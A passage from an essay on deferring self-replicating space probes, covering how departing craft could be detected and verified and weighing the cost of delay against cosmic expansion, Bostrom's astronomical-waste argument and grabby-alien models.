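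Larger antennas do better if their operators know where to point them. In 2016 NASA engineers used large radio dishes in California and West Virginia to find India's Chandrayaan-1, a spacecraft about 1.5 metres across that had been silent in lunar orbit for seven years. They knew its old orbit well enough to aim above the Moon's north pole and wait for it to pass, but nobody searches the whole region that way.

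Dong and Akan (2026) write in *CisLunarSense* that no infrastructure tracks objects in the region between the range of ground radars and the Moon. They suggest also using the radio relay on Lunar Gateway, a proposed station near the Moon, as a radar. They calculate that it could detect debris within about 700 km, which would protect the station but leave nearly all of the region unwatched.

Telescopes have a longer reach because they collect sunlight reflected by the object, which has to travel only one way, from the object to Earth. Objects near the Moon are hard to photograph because they can move quickly across the sky. According to *Small-Body Science with the Nautilus Space Observatory* (2026), objects about a metre across can move by more than ten arcseconds per second, enough to cross the width of the full Moon in three minutes. In an ordinary exposure, their light smears into a faint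 streak. Astronomers can recover some of this light by taking many short exposures, shifting each one to follow a guessed path, and adding them up. *Quadratic shift-and-stack for Ground-Based Optical Detection of Faint Cislunar Objects* (2026) applies this approach between Earth and the Moon. It takes a lot of computing because the software has to try a great many paths.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is the most powerful survey telescope for this purpose. It began a ten-year survey on 30 June 2026 and images the sky visible from its site every few nights. A single exposure can record objects of about magnitude 24.5, roughly 25 million times fainter than the naked eye can see. An object's brightness depends on its size, its distance and how much light its surface reflects. The table is for an object that reflects 15% of sunlight, like a fairly typical asteroid, and whose sunlit side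 faces Earth.

| Width of object | Farthest distance for one Rubin exposure | Time to cover that distance at 10 km per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.4 million km (9 times as far as the Moon) | 4 days |
| 10 metres | 29 million km | 5 weeks |
| 100 metres | 165 million km (slightly more than the distance to the Sun) | 6 months |

These are best cases, because motion across the sky and a dark coating both reduce the range, and Rubin cannot point towards the Sun or at the far northern sky. A large solar array facing Earth would increase the range. Rubin would therefore have a good chance of recording a 10-metre craft within a few weeks of departure, but a 1-metre craft could easily pass out of range between two visits to the same patch of sky.

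Other governments could not rely on Rubin alone, because it is largely an American facility. Its public alerts leave out classified satellites, and the observatory holds back its full images for 80 hours, both at the request of US security agencies. The asteroid catalogues can mistake a spacecraft for an asteroid, since the people who run them are looking for asteroids. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center announced a new asteroid and withdrew the announcement within a day, after realising that the object was the Tesla car SpaceX had sent into orbit around the Sun in 2018.

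### Departures from the Moon and the asteroids

A craft that leaves from the Moon or an asteroid does not need a large rocket, and the satellites that watch for rocket exhaust point at Earth. The ion engines on NASA's Dawn probe each produced a thrust about equal to the weight of a sheet of paper. From millions of kilometres away, the glow of such an engine would be too faint to see, so observers would have to rely on sunlight reflecting from the craft. A solar sail, which is pushed by sunlight, can be large and shiny, but like a mirror it is bright only from the direction in which it reflects the Sun.

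Repeated observations can still reveal that an object is artificial. In 2020 astronomers found an apparent asteroid, 2020 SO, whose path showed that sunlight was pushing it more than it would push a solid rock. It turned out to be a hollow rocket stage from a 1966 Moon mission. An engine firing would change an object's path even more. The method requires someone to notice the object first and then track it for weeks or months.

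A factory is easier to find than the craft it launches. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph the Moon's surface at about half a metre per pixel, so a launch track three kilometres long would stand out. The launches themselves would be much harder to photograph from lunar orbit, since each craft would leave the track within seconds and without exhaust.

Nobody has comparable pictures of the asteroids. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, cites a 2011 proposal to look for asteroid mining by its extra infrared glow. Such a search might succeed only after a factory had grown for years. An asteroid one kilometre wide in the main belt absorbs about 150 megawatts of sunlight and gives it off as heat. A seed factory using two megawatts, roughly what the 1980 NASA design needed, would add about 1% to that, well within the uncertainty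 about the asteroid's size and surface. If the factory doubled its power use every year, it would take about six years to match the asteroid's natural heat. NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope for finding asteroids near Earth, should launch in 2027 and could notice a change that large on a nearby asteroid.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) asks what traces alien probes would have left if they had once copied themselves in the solar system. He concludes that their processing of asteroids would be hard to tell from natural processes. He finds the Moon more promising because a probe might have built nuclear reactors from lunar material, which would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the ground. Such evidence could reveal past activity, but it would be of little help to a government trying to stop a factory,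 since inspectors would need samples from the right spot and the evidence would appear only after the reactor had been running.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) expects machine expansion to be deliberately modest, with small probes, little waste and slow copying. He offers this to explain why astronomers see no alien empires. He assumes that cautious AI would keep replication under control, which would not hold for a badly aligned system or a hurried company. But his prediction about visibility doesn't depend on good intentions, because any factory that uses only a few megawatts is hard to see.

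### The energy of a fast probe

Speed makes a launch easier to notice. At speeds well below that of light, the kinetic energy of a probe is

E = ½ × m × v²

One kilogram moving at 10% of the speed of light (30,000 kilometres per second) carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, or 108 kilotons of TNT, about seven Hiroshima bombs. The table includes the relativistic correction, which matters at the higher speeds.

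| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy of 1 kg | TNT equivalent | Average power over 10 minutes | Average power over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 × 10¹² J | 1.1 kilotons | 7.5 gigawatts | 140 kilowatts |
| 10% | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 108 kilotons | 750 gigawatts | 14 megawatts |
| 20% | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ J | 440 kilotons | 3.1 terawatts | 59 megawatts |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 3.3 megatons | 23 terawatts | 440 megawatts |
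| 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 131 megatons | 910 terawatts | 17 gigawatts |

The comparison with bombs can mislead, because a bomb releases its energy in about a microsecond. Telescopes and satellites detect power, and a launcher that spreads the work over a year needs far less of it. Accelerating a kilogram to half the speed of light in ten minutes would take more than the roughly 20 terawatts humanity now uses, while doing it in a year would take less than half the output of one large nuclear reactor. These figures are minimums, because no engine turns all its energy into motion. A rocket with a constant exhaust speed has to put at least one and a half times the probe's final energy into its exhaust.

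Slow probes take little energy to launch. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which he equates to a few hours' output from a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth. Collecting that much energy would take about nine hours even with perfect conversion, but either way such a launch would not stand out from ordinary industry in space.

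### Exhaust from a starship

The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin asked in 1995 whether astronomers could see alien starships. Centauri Dreams' *To Detect a Starship* (2012) summarizes his results. His standard ship has a mass of a million tonnes and accelerates at about a hundredth of Earth's gravity. It needs 1,500 terawatts, compared with about 0.1 terawatts for the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket.

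Gamma rays are a poor signal. A ship emitting 10,000 terawatts of them from one light-year away would send about 7.5 photons a year through each square metre of detector. X-rays from a fusion engine cannot be distinguished from the background beyond about 10 light-years. Visible light can be detected from the greatest distance. The Hubble telescope could detect an antimatter ship about 300 light-years away if the ship's 120,000-terawatt exhaust were emitted as visible light in a cone pointing at Earth.

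The probes that concern a deferral would be much smaller than that antimatter ship. If power shrinks in proportion to mass, a one-kilogram version would emit 120 megawatts. The distance at which a telescope can detect a light grows with the square root of the light's power, so Rubin could see the small version out to about 60 times the Earth–Sun distance, or twice as far as Neptune. Monitors would have one advantage over Zubrin's astronomers, since a departing ship points its exhaust roughly toward where it launched.

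*Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) suggests that a ship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions might give off flashes of hard X-rays. Satellites that watch for nuclear tests would have a good chance of detecting these flashes near Earth. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 already forbids nuclear explosions in space. According to *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022), a fusion engine burning deuterium and helium-3 would leave a trail of hot helium that glows for the first 1 to 10 kilometres. Nobody has yet properly calculated how far away existing telescopes could detect this glow.

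All these signals stop when the engine shuts off. A probe coasting at 10% of light speed is small and dark, and the next chance to detect it comes when it brakes. Zubrin calculated that a large ship braking with a magnetic sail, a field that drags against the thin gas between the stars, would emit radio waves. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012) reports that a six-kilometre antenna in space could detect his million-tonne fusion ship from 400 light-years away. The range falls with the square root of the ship's mass, so a craft braking at Alpha Centauri would have to weigh more than about 100 tonnes for the same antenna to detect it. The antenna would have to be at least twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, because the solar wind near Earth blocks radio waves at these low frequencies. By the time the signal arrived, the probe would have been at its destination for more than four years.

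### Lasers and sails

The best worked-out plan for pushing a sail with a laser is Breakthrough Starshot, which its funder put on hold in 2024. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* treats the project as abandoned, but Benford (2026), in *Starshot is a success part i*, argues that its research phase met its aims.

*The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (Parkin, 2018) describes a craft that weighs 3.6 grams, including a sail 4.1 metres wide. A laser array 2.7 kilometres across shines on the sail for eight minutes, with a peak power of 200 gigawatts, until the craft reaches 20% of light speed. The array draws 63 gigawatt-hours from storage to give the craft 1.9 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. The atmosphere blocks about 30% of the light, or some 60 gigawatts at full power. By the end, less than a fifth of the beam hits the sail, and the rest goes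 past it into space.

Nobody could build this array unnoticed, because it would cover several square kilometres and appear in commercial satellite pictures for years before its first shot. Any military would want to know about it, whatever its views on space settlement, because a laser of that power is also a weapon, as Scientific American points out. Faster probes need even larger arrays. In Parkin's model, accelerating the same one-gram payload to 90% of light speed takes an array about 35 kilometres wide and 24 terawatts of power.

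A laser launching craft in deep space might be detected from the light that leaks around the sail. Guillochon and Loeb (2015), in *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems*, calculated that accelerating a one-tonne craft at one Earth gravity takes a 1.5-terawatt beam. They assumed microwaves, about a tenth of which would leak around the sail, and found that radio telescopes could detect the leak from over 300 light-years away. Benford and Benford (2016), in *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable*, argue that such beams may be the most noticeable emission from an advanced civilisation.

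*Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails* (Guillochon and Loeb, 2026) repeats the analysis for near-infrared lasers. An array 10 to 40 kilometres across would leak about 80 gigawatts, and NASA's new Roman telescope could detect the resulting 30-second flash from anywhere in the Milky Way if the beam pointed at it. Monitors could miss a launch because the leaked light spreads so little. At the distance between Earth and the Sun, its central patch is only about ten kilometres wide, so a nearby telescope outside the beam could miss a flash that a telescope in its path would record from 26,000 light-years away.

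Nearby monitors should look for the sail instead. If it scattered 0.1% of the beam in all directions, from as far away as the Sun it would look like a star of about 17th magnitude, which a good amateur telescope can photograph. It would shine for about 11 hours while the craft sped up to 400 kilometres per second, only 0.13% of light speed.

### Knowing whose it is, and in time

A detector can work correctly and still leave doubt about what it detected. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel decided it was probably not a bomb, many intelligence analysts thought it was, and no government has ever admitted to a test. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off Norway and took it for a possible American missile, but it was carrying instruments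 to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the crews.

Old hardware can also be hard to identify. Before a rocket stage hit the far side of the Moon in March 2022, trackers first identified it as SpaceX's and then as part of a Chinese rocket from 2014. China denied this, but astronomers in Arizona later matched the stage's colour and motion to the Chinese rocket. Trackers can tell the origin of a launch from Earth at once from the launch site, but they would have to identify a craft first seen halfway to Jupiter from evidence like its colour and motion, while it was still moving away.

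Even a correct identification is useful only if it leaves time to act.

| Departure | How long the launch lasts | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed factory on a rocket from Earth | About ten minutes to orbit, then days to the Moon or years to the main asteroid belt | Intercepting it, or refusing later shipments of parts |
| Ion-powered craft leaving an asteroid | Years | Intercepting it, if anyone has found it |
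| Fusion ship with Zubrin's acceleration | Nine and a half years to reach 10% of light speed | Intercepting it in the first few weeks |
| Starshot's sail | Eight minutes | Switching off the laser |

After a month, Zubrin's ship would be moving at 260 kilometres per second, fifteen times as fast as Voyager 1, and no existing spacecraft could catch it. Only a faster probe could, and the deferral forbids such probes.

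Arms control has dealt with some of these detection problems. From the 1970s onwards, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos and submarines but could not look inside a missile, so later treaties added inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Americans were stationed for years at the gate of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk, where they X-rayed large shipments to check that no banned missile was leaving as a permitted one. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed inspectors to choose a missile and count its warheads, but it expired in February 2026.

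Checking a payload before launch would be the closest equivalent to X-raying a missile, but it would be harder. An X-ray can show a missile's size, but not what software a set of robots will run after launch.

The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a better model for factories already in space, because it bases the frequency of its checks on how quickly cheating could succeed. It aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if a state could turn the material into a weapon in that time, and allows up to a year for material that needs much more processing. Checks on a seed factory would similarly depend on its doubling time. Between annual inspections, a factory that doubles every year would only double in size, while one that doubles every month would grow about 4,000-fold. Inspectors could not visit in person even once a year, since NASA's Dawn spacecraft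 took almost four years to reach the asteroid Vesta. They would have to fit cameras and power meters to the factory before it left Earth.

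## The cost of waiting in galaxies that move out of reach

Even if a deferral stopped every forbidden launch, the expansion of space would still carry a few more galaxies each year too far away for any later launch to reach. Those galaxies hold an enormous number of stars but are a tiny share of the galaxies still within reach. Arguments about waiting depend heavily on whether someone measures the loss by the number of stars or by the share of galaxies.

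### Why later launches reach less

On the largest scales, galaxies move apart like marks on a stretching rubber band, so a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds the Milky Way and the other 54 galaxies of its Local Group together, so they will stay within reach. Everything beyond the Local Group is moving away at increasing speed. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In their standard model, its density never changes, and distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

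The distance to a far galaxy grows while a spacecraft travels toward it. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach any galaxy currently within 16.5 billion light-years, but none farther away. This region, called the reachable universe, holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Some of them are already receding faster than light, but light can still reach them because the expansion also carries the light along.

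The reachable sphere has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to the commonly quoted one part in 5 billion and puts the loss at about three galaxies a year. Losing the first 1% would take around 50 million years. By his estimates, about 20% would be gone after a billion years and 80% after 10 billion, and only the Local Group would be left after roughly 150 billion years.

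Slower probes lose nearly the same proportion of their reachable galaxies to delay. A probe that maintains half the speed of light can go half as far, so it reaches an eighth as many galaxies, but its range shrinks by only half a light-year for each year of delay. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes would reach only 4.1 billion galaxies, partly because they coast, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg also counted about half as many galaxies in a given volume as Ord does.

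Even without a delay, nobody would reach the galaxies lost this year for a very long time. Light leaving today would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. By Ord's equations, it would take about 400 billion years to reach those now at the very edge. Every star like today's Sun will have burned out long before then, although small, dim stars will still be shining.

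These figures assume that dark energy stays constant, which is less certain than it was when Ord wrote. In March 2025 DESI, a project that maps galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mysterious Dark Energy Might Be Weakening* puts the evidence at no more than 4.2 sigma, about a one-in-50,000 chance of a fluke. Physicists require five sigma for a discovery. Turyshev's *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026) calls the standard model's mismatch with the data mild and works out how errors in measuring supernovae could look like a change in dark energy. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of another galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either.

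The effect of a deferral depends mostly on whether the acceleration continues. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reports that it does for now. If dark energy thins out slowly and the acceleration lasts, the reachable universe still has an edge, though a more distant one, and waiting loses somewhat fewer galaxies than Ord's figures imply. If the acceleration stops for good, there is no edge, and a delay puts no galaxy permanently out of reach. Dark energy that grew denser would be much worse, because the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving a civilisation far less time.

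### Bostrom's argument for safety over speed

The best-known argument about the losses from delay counts lives instead of galaxies. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about 10¹³ stars that includes the Milky Way. He uses estimates that machines around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The machines around each star could then simulate 10²⁵ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that software can have a life worth living, he also gives a lower estimate of more than 10 trillion lives a second, based on 10 billion biological humans around each star.

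Although these numbers alone are a reason to hurry, Bostrom concludes that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should make safety "priority number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total possible well-being. A catastrophe that ends humanity, or permanently ruins its prospects, loses nearly all of it. He estimates that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

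The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers use it to mean the loss if expansion fails or goes badly, which is far larger than the loss from starting late.

### The break-even rule

Bostrom's comparison leads to a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that settlement goes well if it starts now, and *p*′ the chance if it starts after *T* years. Let *V* be the value of a good outcome that starts now, and λ (lambda) the share of the reachable universe lost each year. Starting now has an expected value of *pV*. Starting later has an expected value of *p*′*V*(1 − λ*T*), because some of the galaxies have gone. Waiting is better if

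*p*′(1 − λ*T*) > *p*

While λ*T* is small, as it is for any delay of less than a few hundred million years, this is almost the same as

(*p*′ − *p*) / *p* > λ*T*

A delay is worth it if it raises the chance of a good outcome, proportionally, by more than the number of years times the yearly loss. With λ at one part in 5.5 billion:

| Delay | Galaxies lost | Proportional improvement needed | A 50% chance must rise to | Or a probe at 99% of light speed must get faster by |
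|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | About 300 | 1 in 55 million | 50.0000009% | 1.8 metres per second |
| 10,000 years | About 30,000 | 1 in 550,000 | 50.00009% | 180 metres per second |
| 10 million years | About 30 million | 1 in 550 | 50.09% | 180 kilometres per second |

The last column is based on Ord's point that a delay can also make up for its own losses if it leads to better spacecraft. He suggests that increasing their speed by one part in 5 billion would make up for a year's delay. The increase needed is actually about a third of that, because the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of the speed. A century's delay would be made up for if engineers used it to make the probes faster by a brisk walking pace.

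Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is conservative. At Ord's rate, raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% would justify waiting about 110 million years.

These thresholds are far too small to measure, so the size of λ hardly matters. If λ were a thousand times larger, an improvement of only 1 in 55,000 would still justify a century's delay. The decision depends on whether a deferral would help at all. A deferral that gave engineers time to find a serious flaw in a probe's AI would easily meet the threshold, but one that pushed launches into secret programmes with less testing would not, however few galaxies moved out of reach in the meantime.

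### What the rule leaves out

In the rule, *p*′ is the chance of success after accounting for everything that happens during the wait, including disasters on Earth. Even a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction is 5,500 times the fraction of reachable galaxies lost each year, so a long wait on one planet could be a mistake for reasons unrelated to cosmic expansion.

The rule also assumes that neither alien civilisations nor other people take the stars in the meantime. Humanity as a whole loses one part in 5.5 billion if everyone waits, but a state that waits while its rivals launch could lose its entire share of the nearby stars. The rule therefore strongly supports a deferral that everyone keeps, but gives a government that expects others to cheat little reason to wait.

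The table's figures rest on the assumption that value is proportional to resources, so twice as many galaxies are twice as good. Bostrom points out that money does not work this way, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. If value instead grows with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, a 10-million-year delay matters much less. The natural logarithm of 20 billion is about 24, and the delay lowers it by only 0.0018, or less than 0.01%. The improvement needed is then about 24 times smaller than in the table. Someone whose aims would fit inside the Milky Way loses no territory they need, because the Milky Way will stay within reach.

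Bostrom expects diminishing returns to be weaker once technology can turn resources into longer lives and larger minds. That could raise the cost of waiting again, but no higher than the figures in the table.

### Discounting and people alive today

Discounting future years adds far more to the cost of waiting than the loss of galaxies does. Someone who cares 3% less about each successive year would accept a ten-year delay only if it raised the chance of success by a proportional 34%. They would accept a century's delay only if it raised that chance 19-fold, which is impossible unless the chance starts below about 5%. Even a discount rate of 0.1% a year would raise the proportional improvement required for a century's delay from 1 in 55 million without discounting to about 10%.

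At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about one part in 7 trillion of the same benefit today. People who discount this steeply would lose almost nothing they value if distant galaxies moved out of reach, so their objection to a deferral would concern nearer things, such as profits from industry in the solar system or a rival's lead there.

Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers the view that only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. On this view, nothing is lost when galaxies move out of reach if nobody alive today will live to use the resources of other stars. Extinction would still cut short every existing life, by 40 years on average in Bostrom's example. Someone who holds this view must weigh that very large harm against poverty and disease.

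The answer is different if advanced technology could keep some of today's people alive indefinitely. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. People alive now would then have a strong interest in speed, since they must survive until the technology arrives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In his models, which count only existing people, the best delay before launching superintelligence is usually a few years at most, unless the initial danger is very high and safety research is slow. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of position "abhorrent". He is 58 and sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chance of reaching 65, so his objection doesn't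 depend on caring about future generations.

Little of this urgency applies to space settlement. People need medicine to survive ageing, and a government can allow AI-designed medicine while forbidding self-replicating probes. A person who expects to live for thousands of years can wait decades to settle space. Deferral would seriously harm people alive now only if states enforced it by slowing AI itself, as they would in the *AI 2040* scenario.

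Discounting has the opposite effect in Bostrom's AI models. A 3% rate lengthens the best delay because it shrinks the distant benefits of success much more than the immediate loss of life from a failed launch. The break-even rule counts only the value of settlement, not the harm a bad launch might do to people on Earth. An impatient person who thinks a rogue probe or its makers could endanger Earth soon after launch may therefore have good reason to wait.

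### Wasted starlight and a colder universe

Waiting also wastes starlight. The Sun has about 5 billion years left in its present phase, so each year of waiting wastes roughly one part in 5 billion of its remaining light, about the same as the share of galaxies lost each year. For a civilisation living on the light of Sun-like stars, counting this loss would roughly double the improvements needed in the table. Red dwarfs burn for up to trillions of years, so waiting wastes a much smaller share of their light.

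Starlight may not be the main resource, however. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. By Ord's figures, matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. Settlers who could build power stations that use this process would lose little by missing a few million years of starlight.

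Sandberg and his co-authors go further and argue that a patient civilisation should leave most of its energy unused for a very long time. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, proportional to the temperature of whatever absorbs it. The coldest heat sink available throughout space is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, this radiation will cool to a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in some 1.4 trillion years. The same energy could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. On these figures, the mass of Earth, turned into energy and used at that time, would power more computing than the whole observable universe would today. They offer this as a reason why nobody sees aliens, who may be dormant until the universe is cold enough.

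They accept that the real gain would be smaller. The cosmic background will cool to about a hundred-millionth of a degree in roughly 270 billion years. Below that temperature, quantum effects cause errors that further cooling does not reduce. Starting then would still allow a few hundred million times as much computing.

Even if civilisations should save their energy until the universe is colder, as the aestivation hypothesis holds, that is no reason to delay launches. The cosmic background is cooling by only about one part in 14 billion a year, so waiting a century on Earth gains practically nothing, and settlers can save their energy just as well after they arrive. The hypothesis itself has civilisations expand first and sleep afterwards, because galaxies that nobody has reached still drift away. If it is right, though, starlight wasted during a delay would not count as a loss, since nobody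 would want to spend much energy this early.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the hypothesis's physics, arguing that a computer does not have to send its waste heat to the background radiation. A machine can run on the many temperature differences in today's universe, such as those between hot stars and cold gas, and put its waste into other matter under its control. Each bit of order used up erases one bit of error, at any temperature or date. Waiting for the universe to cool becomes worthwhile only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted those differences.

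The rebuttal is persuasive on the main point, because the original argument needs a store of energy that can do work but cannot absorb disorder, and few real objects behave like that. Bennett and his co-authors concede that neither side has a realistic model of the far future. If they are right, unused starlight is a real loss, and a falling background temperature is an extra reason to take control of even cold, inert matter early. A civilisation that accepted this would want to launch sooner, but the galaxies and starlight lost in a century of waiting would still be only about one part in 25 million of the total.

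## The cost of waiting if alien civilisations are expanding

The break-even rule assumes that the stars stay empty while humanity waits. Rival states might agree to a deferral, but humans cannot negotiate one with an alien civilisation that is already expanding towards them. If such civilisations exist, each year of delay lets them take space that humans could have settled.

The best-known estimate of how far away expanding alien civilisations are comes from the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues. Their 2021 paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, defines a "grabby" civilisation as one that expands fast, lasts, and visibly changes the space it takes. Nobody like humans can later evolve inside that space. Astronomers have never seen a grabby civilisation, so the argument for them rests on how oddly early humanity seems to have appeared in the universe's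 history.

### Why humans look early

Evolution may have had to pass several "hard steps" to get from dead matter to a technological species. A step is hard if it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never complete it. If there are *n* such steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance, and one that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953 to describe cancer, which typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell.

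About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If planets around those stars can support life, nearly all advanced life should appear on them in the very distant future. Assuming that advanced life must pass through six hard steps to evolve, Hanson and colleagues find that humans are among the earliest 11% of civilisations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, humans are in the earliest 1%.

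One way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that small, long-lived stars are poor hosts for life. Their planets are often hit by violent flares and may always keep one side facing the star. Hanson and his co-authors reply that these problems matter only if advanced life has to evolve much as it did on Earth. Ocean planets, for example, would avoid most of them.

Robin Hanson and his co-authors prefer to explain humanity's early appearance by a deadline. If expanding, or "grabby", civilisations will soon fill the universe, a species like ours has to appear before they arrive or not at all. We could not have appeared in the trillions of years after that, so our arrival now is no longer surprisingly early.

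### Three numbers from thin evidence

One of the model's three parameters is the power *n*, which depends mainly on the number of hard steps. If a planet completes *n* hard steps just in time, the steps divide its habitable period into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, and 5.4/(*n* + 1) = 1.1 gives *n* = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives *n* = 12.5. The model's middle value is 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. The evidence for *n* is weak because these two estimates come from a single planet and differ by a factor of three.

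The second number is how often grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that today's date is a typical starting date for one. If grabby civilisations appeared much less often, most would start far later than today, and if they appeared much more often, one would probably have reached us already. Hanson and colleagues argue that this method works even if humans never expand, just as a visitor to a strange planet who could tell that she was able to jump 1.3 metres there, compared with half a metre on Earth, would learn about its gravity without jumping.

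The third number is the speed at which civilisations expand. At typical starting dates in the model, a third to a half of the universe is already occupied. If the frontiers moved slowly, people on Earth would see some of these regions as discs in the sky, usually much larger than the full Moon. If they move at nearly the speed of light, the first light from a new civilisation arrives only shortly before its probes, so few observers see it coming. We see no such discs, which fits badly with speeds below about a third of the speed of light, and the paper's estimate is over half the speed of light.

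*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), by the physicist S. Jay Olson, gives a formula for the strength of this effect. Of the civilisations whose light has had time to reach us, a fraction of about 1 − *v*³ would not yet have arrived themselves, where *v* is their speed as a share of light speed. This fraction is 88% at half the speed of light, 27% at 90%, and 3% at 99%.

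From these three numbers, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humans expand too, they would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

### What a late start would cost

Suppose human and alien frontiers approach each other at the same speed and would meet after *T* years if humanity started now. If humanity starts *d* years late and the aliens don't change course, the frontiers meet *d*/2 years later than they would have. Human settlers have then been travelling for *T* − *d*/2 years instead of *T*. Their territory therefore has a slightly smaller radius, and since volume grows with the cube of the radius,

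share of territory lost = 1 − (1 − *d*/2*T*)³ ≈ 3*d*/2*T*

The speed cancels out. If *T* is 488 million years, a delay of 1,000 years costs 3,000/976,000,000, or about one part in 325,000.

The table applies the formula to two of the paper's scenarios, one with *n* = 6 and frontiers moving at half the speed of light, and one with *n* = 12 and frontiers moving at three-quarters of it. Each scenario is calculated at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the time until the nearest meeting. The last column uses the paper's density of 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years).

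| Scenario | Years until meeting | Share lost by waiting 1,000 years | Share lost by waiting 1 million years | Galaxies lost by waiting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 6, half light speed, early meeting | 488 million | 1 in 325,000 | 0.31% | 380 |
| *n* = 6, half light speed, late meeting | 2.2 billion | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.07% | 7,900 |
| *n* = 12, three-quarters light speed, early meeting | 188 million | 1 in 125,000 | 0.8% | 190 |
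| *n* = 12, three-quarters light speed, late meeting | 882 million | 1 in 590,000 | 0.17% | 4,200 |
| No aliens, cosmic expansion only | Never | 1 in 5.5 million | 0.02% | About 3 million |

If alien civilisations are expanding, the share of its potential territory that humanity loses by waiting is 4 to 44 times as large as the share it would lose to cosmic expansion alone. The number of galaxies lost is far smaller, though, because most of the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of our reach would belong to other civilisations anyway. Humanity would be competing for a much smaller territory, so losing a larger share of it would still mean losing fewer galaxies.

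The formula assumes that humans meet aliens in every direction at the time of the first meeting. In most directions the meeting would come later, so the shares in the table are probably too high. They would be too low if human probes were slower than the aliens', though the loss could never be more than about double the share shown. Better engineering during a delay could also offset the loss. In the first row, a century's wait would need to make human probes about 31 metres per second faster to do so, provided that physics allows any improvement.

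None of this changes the conclusion about a deferral lasting decades. In the first row, a century's delay moves the border, which is 244 million light-years away, about 25 light-years closer to Earth. By the break-even rule, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.000015%.

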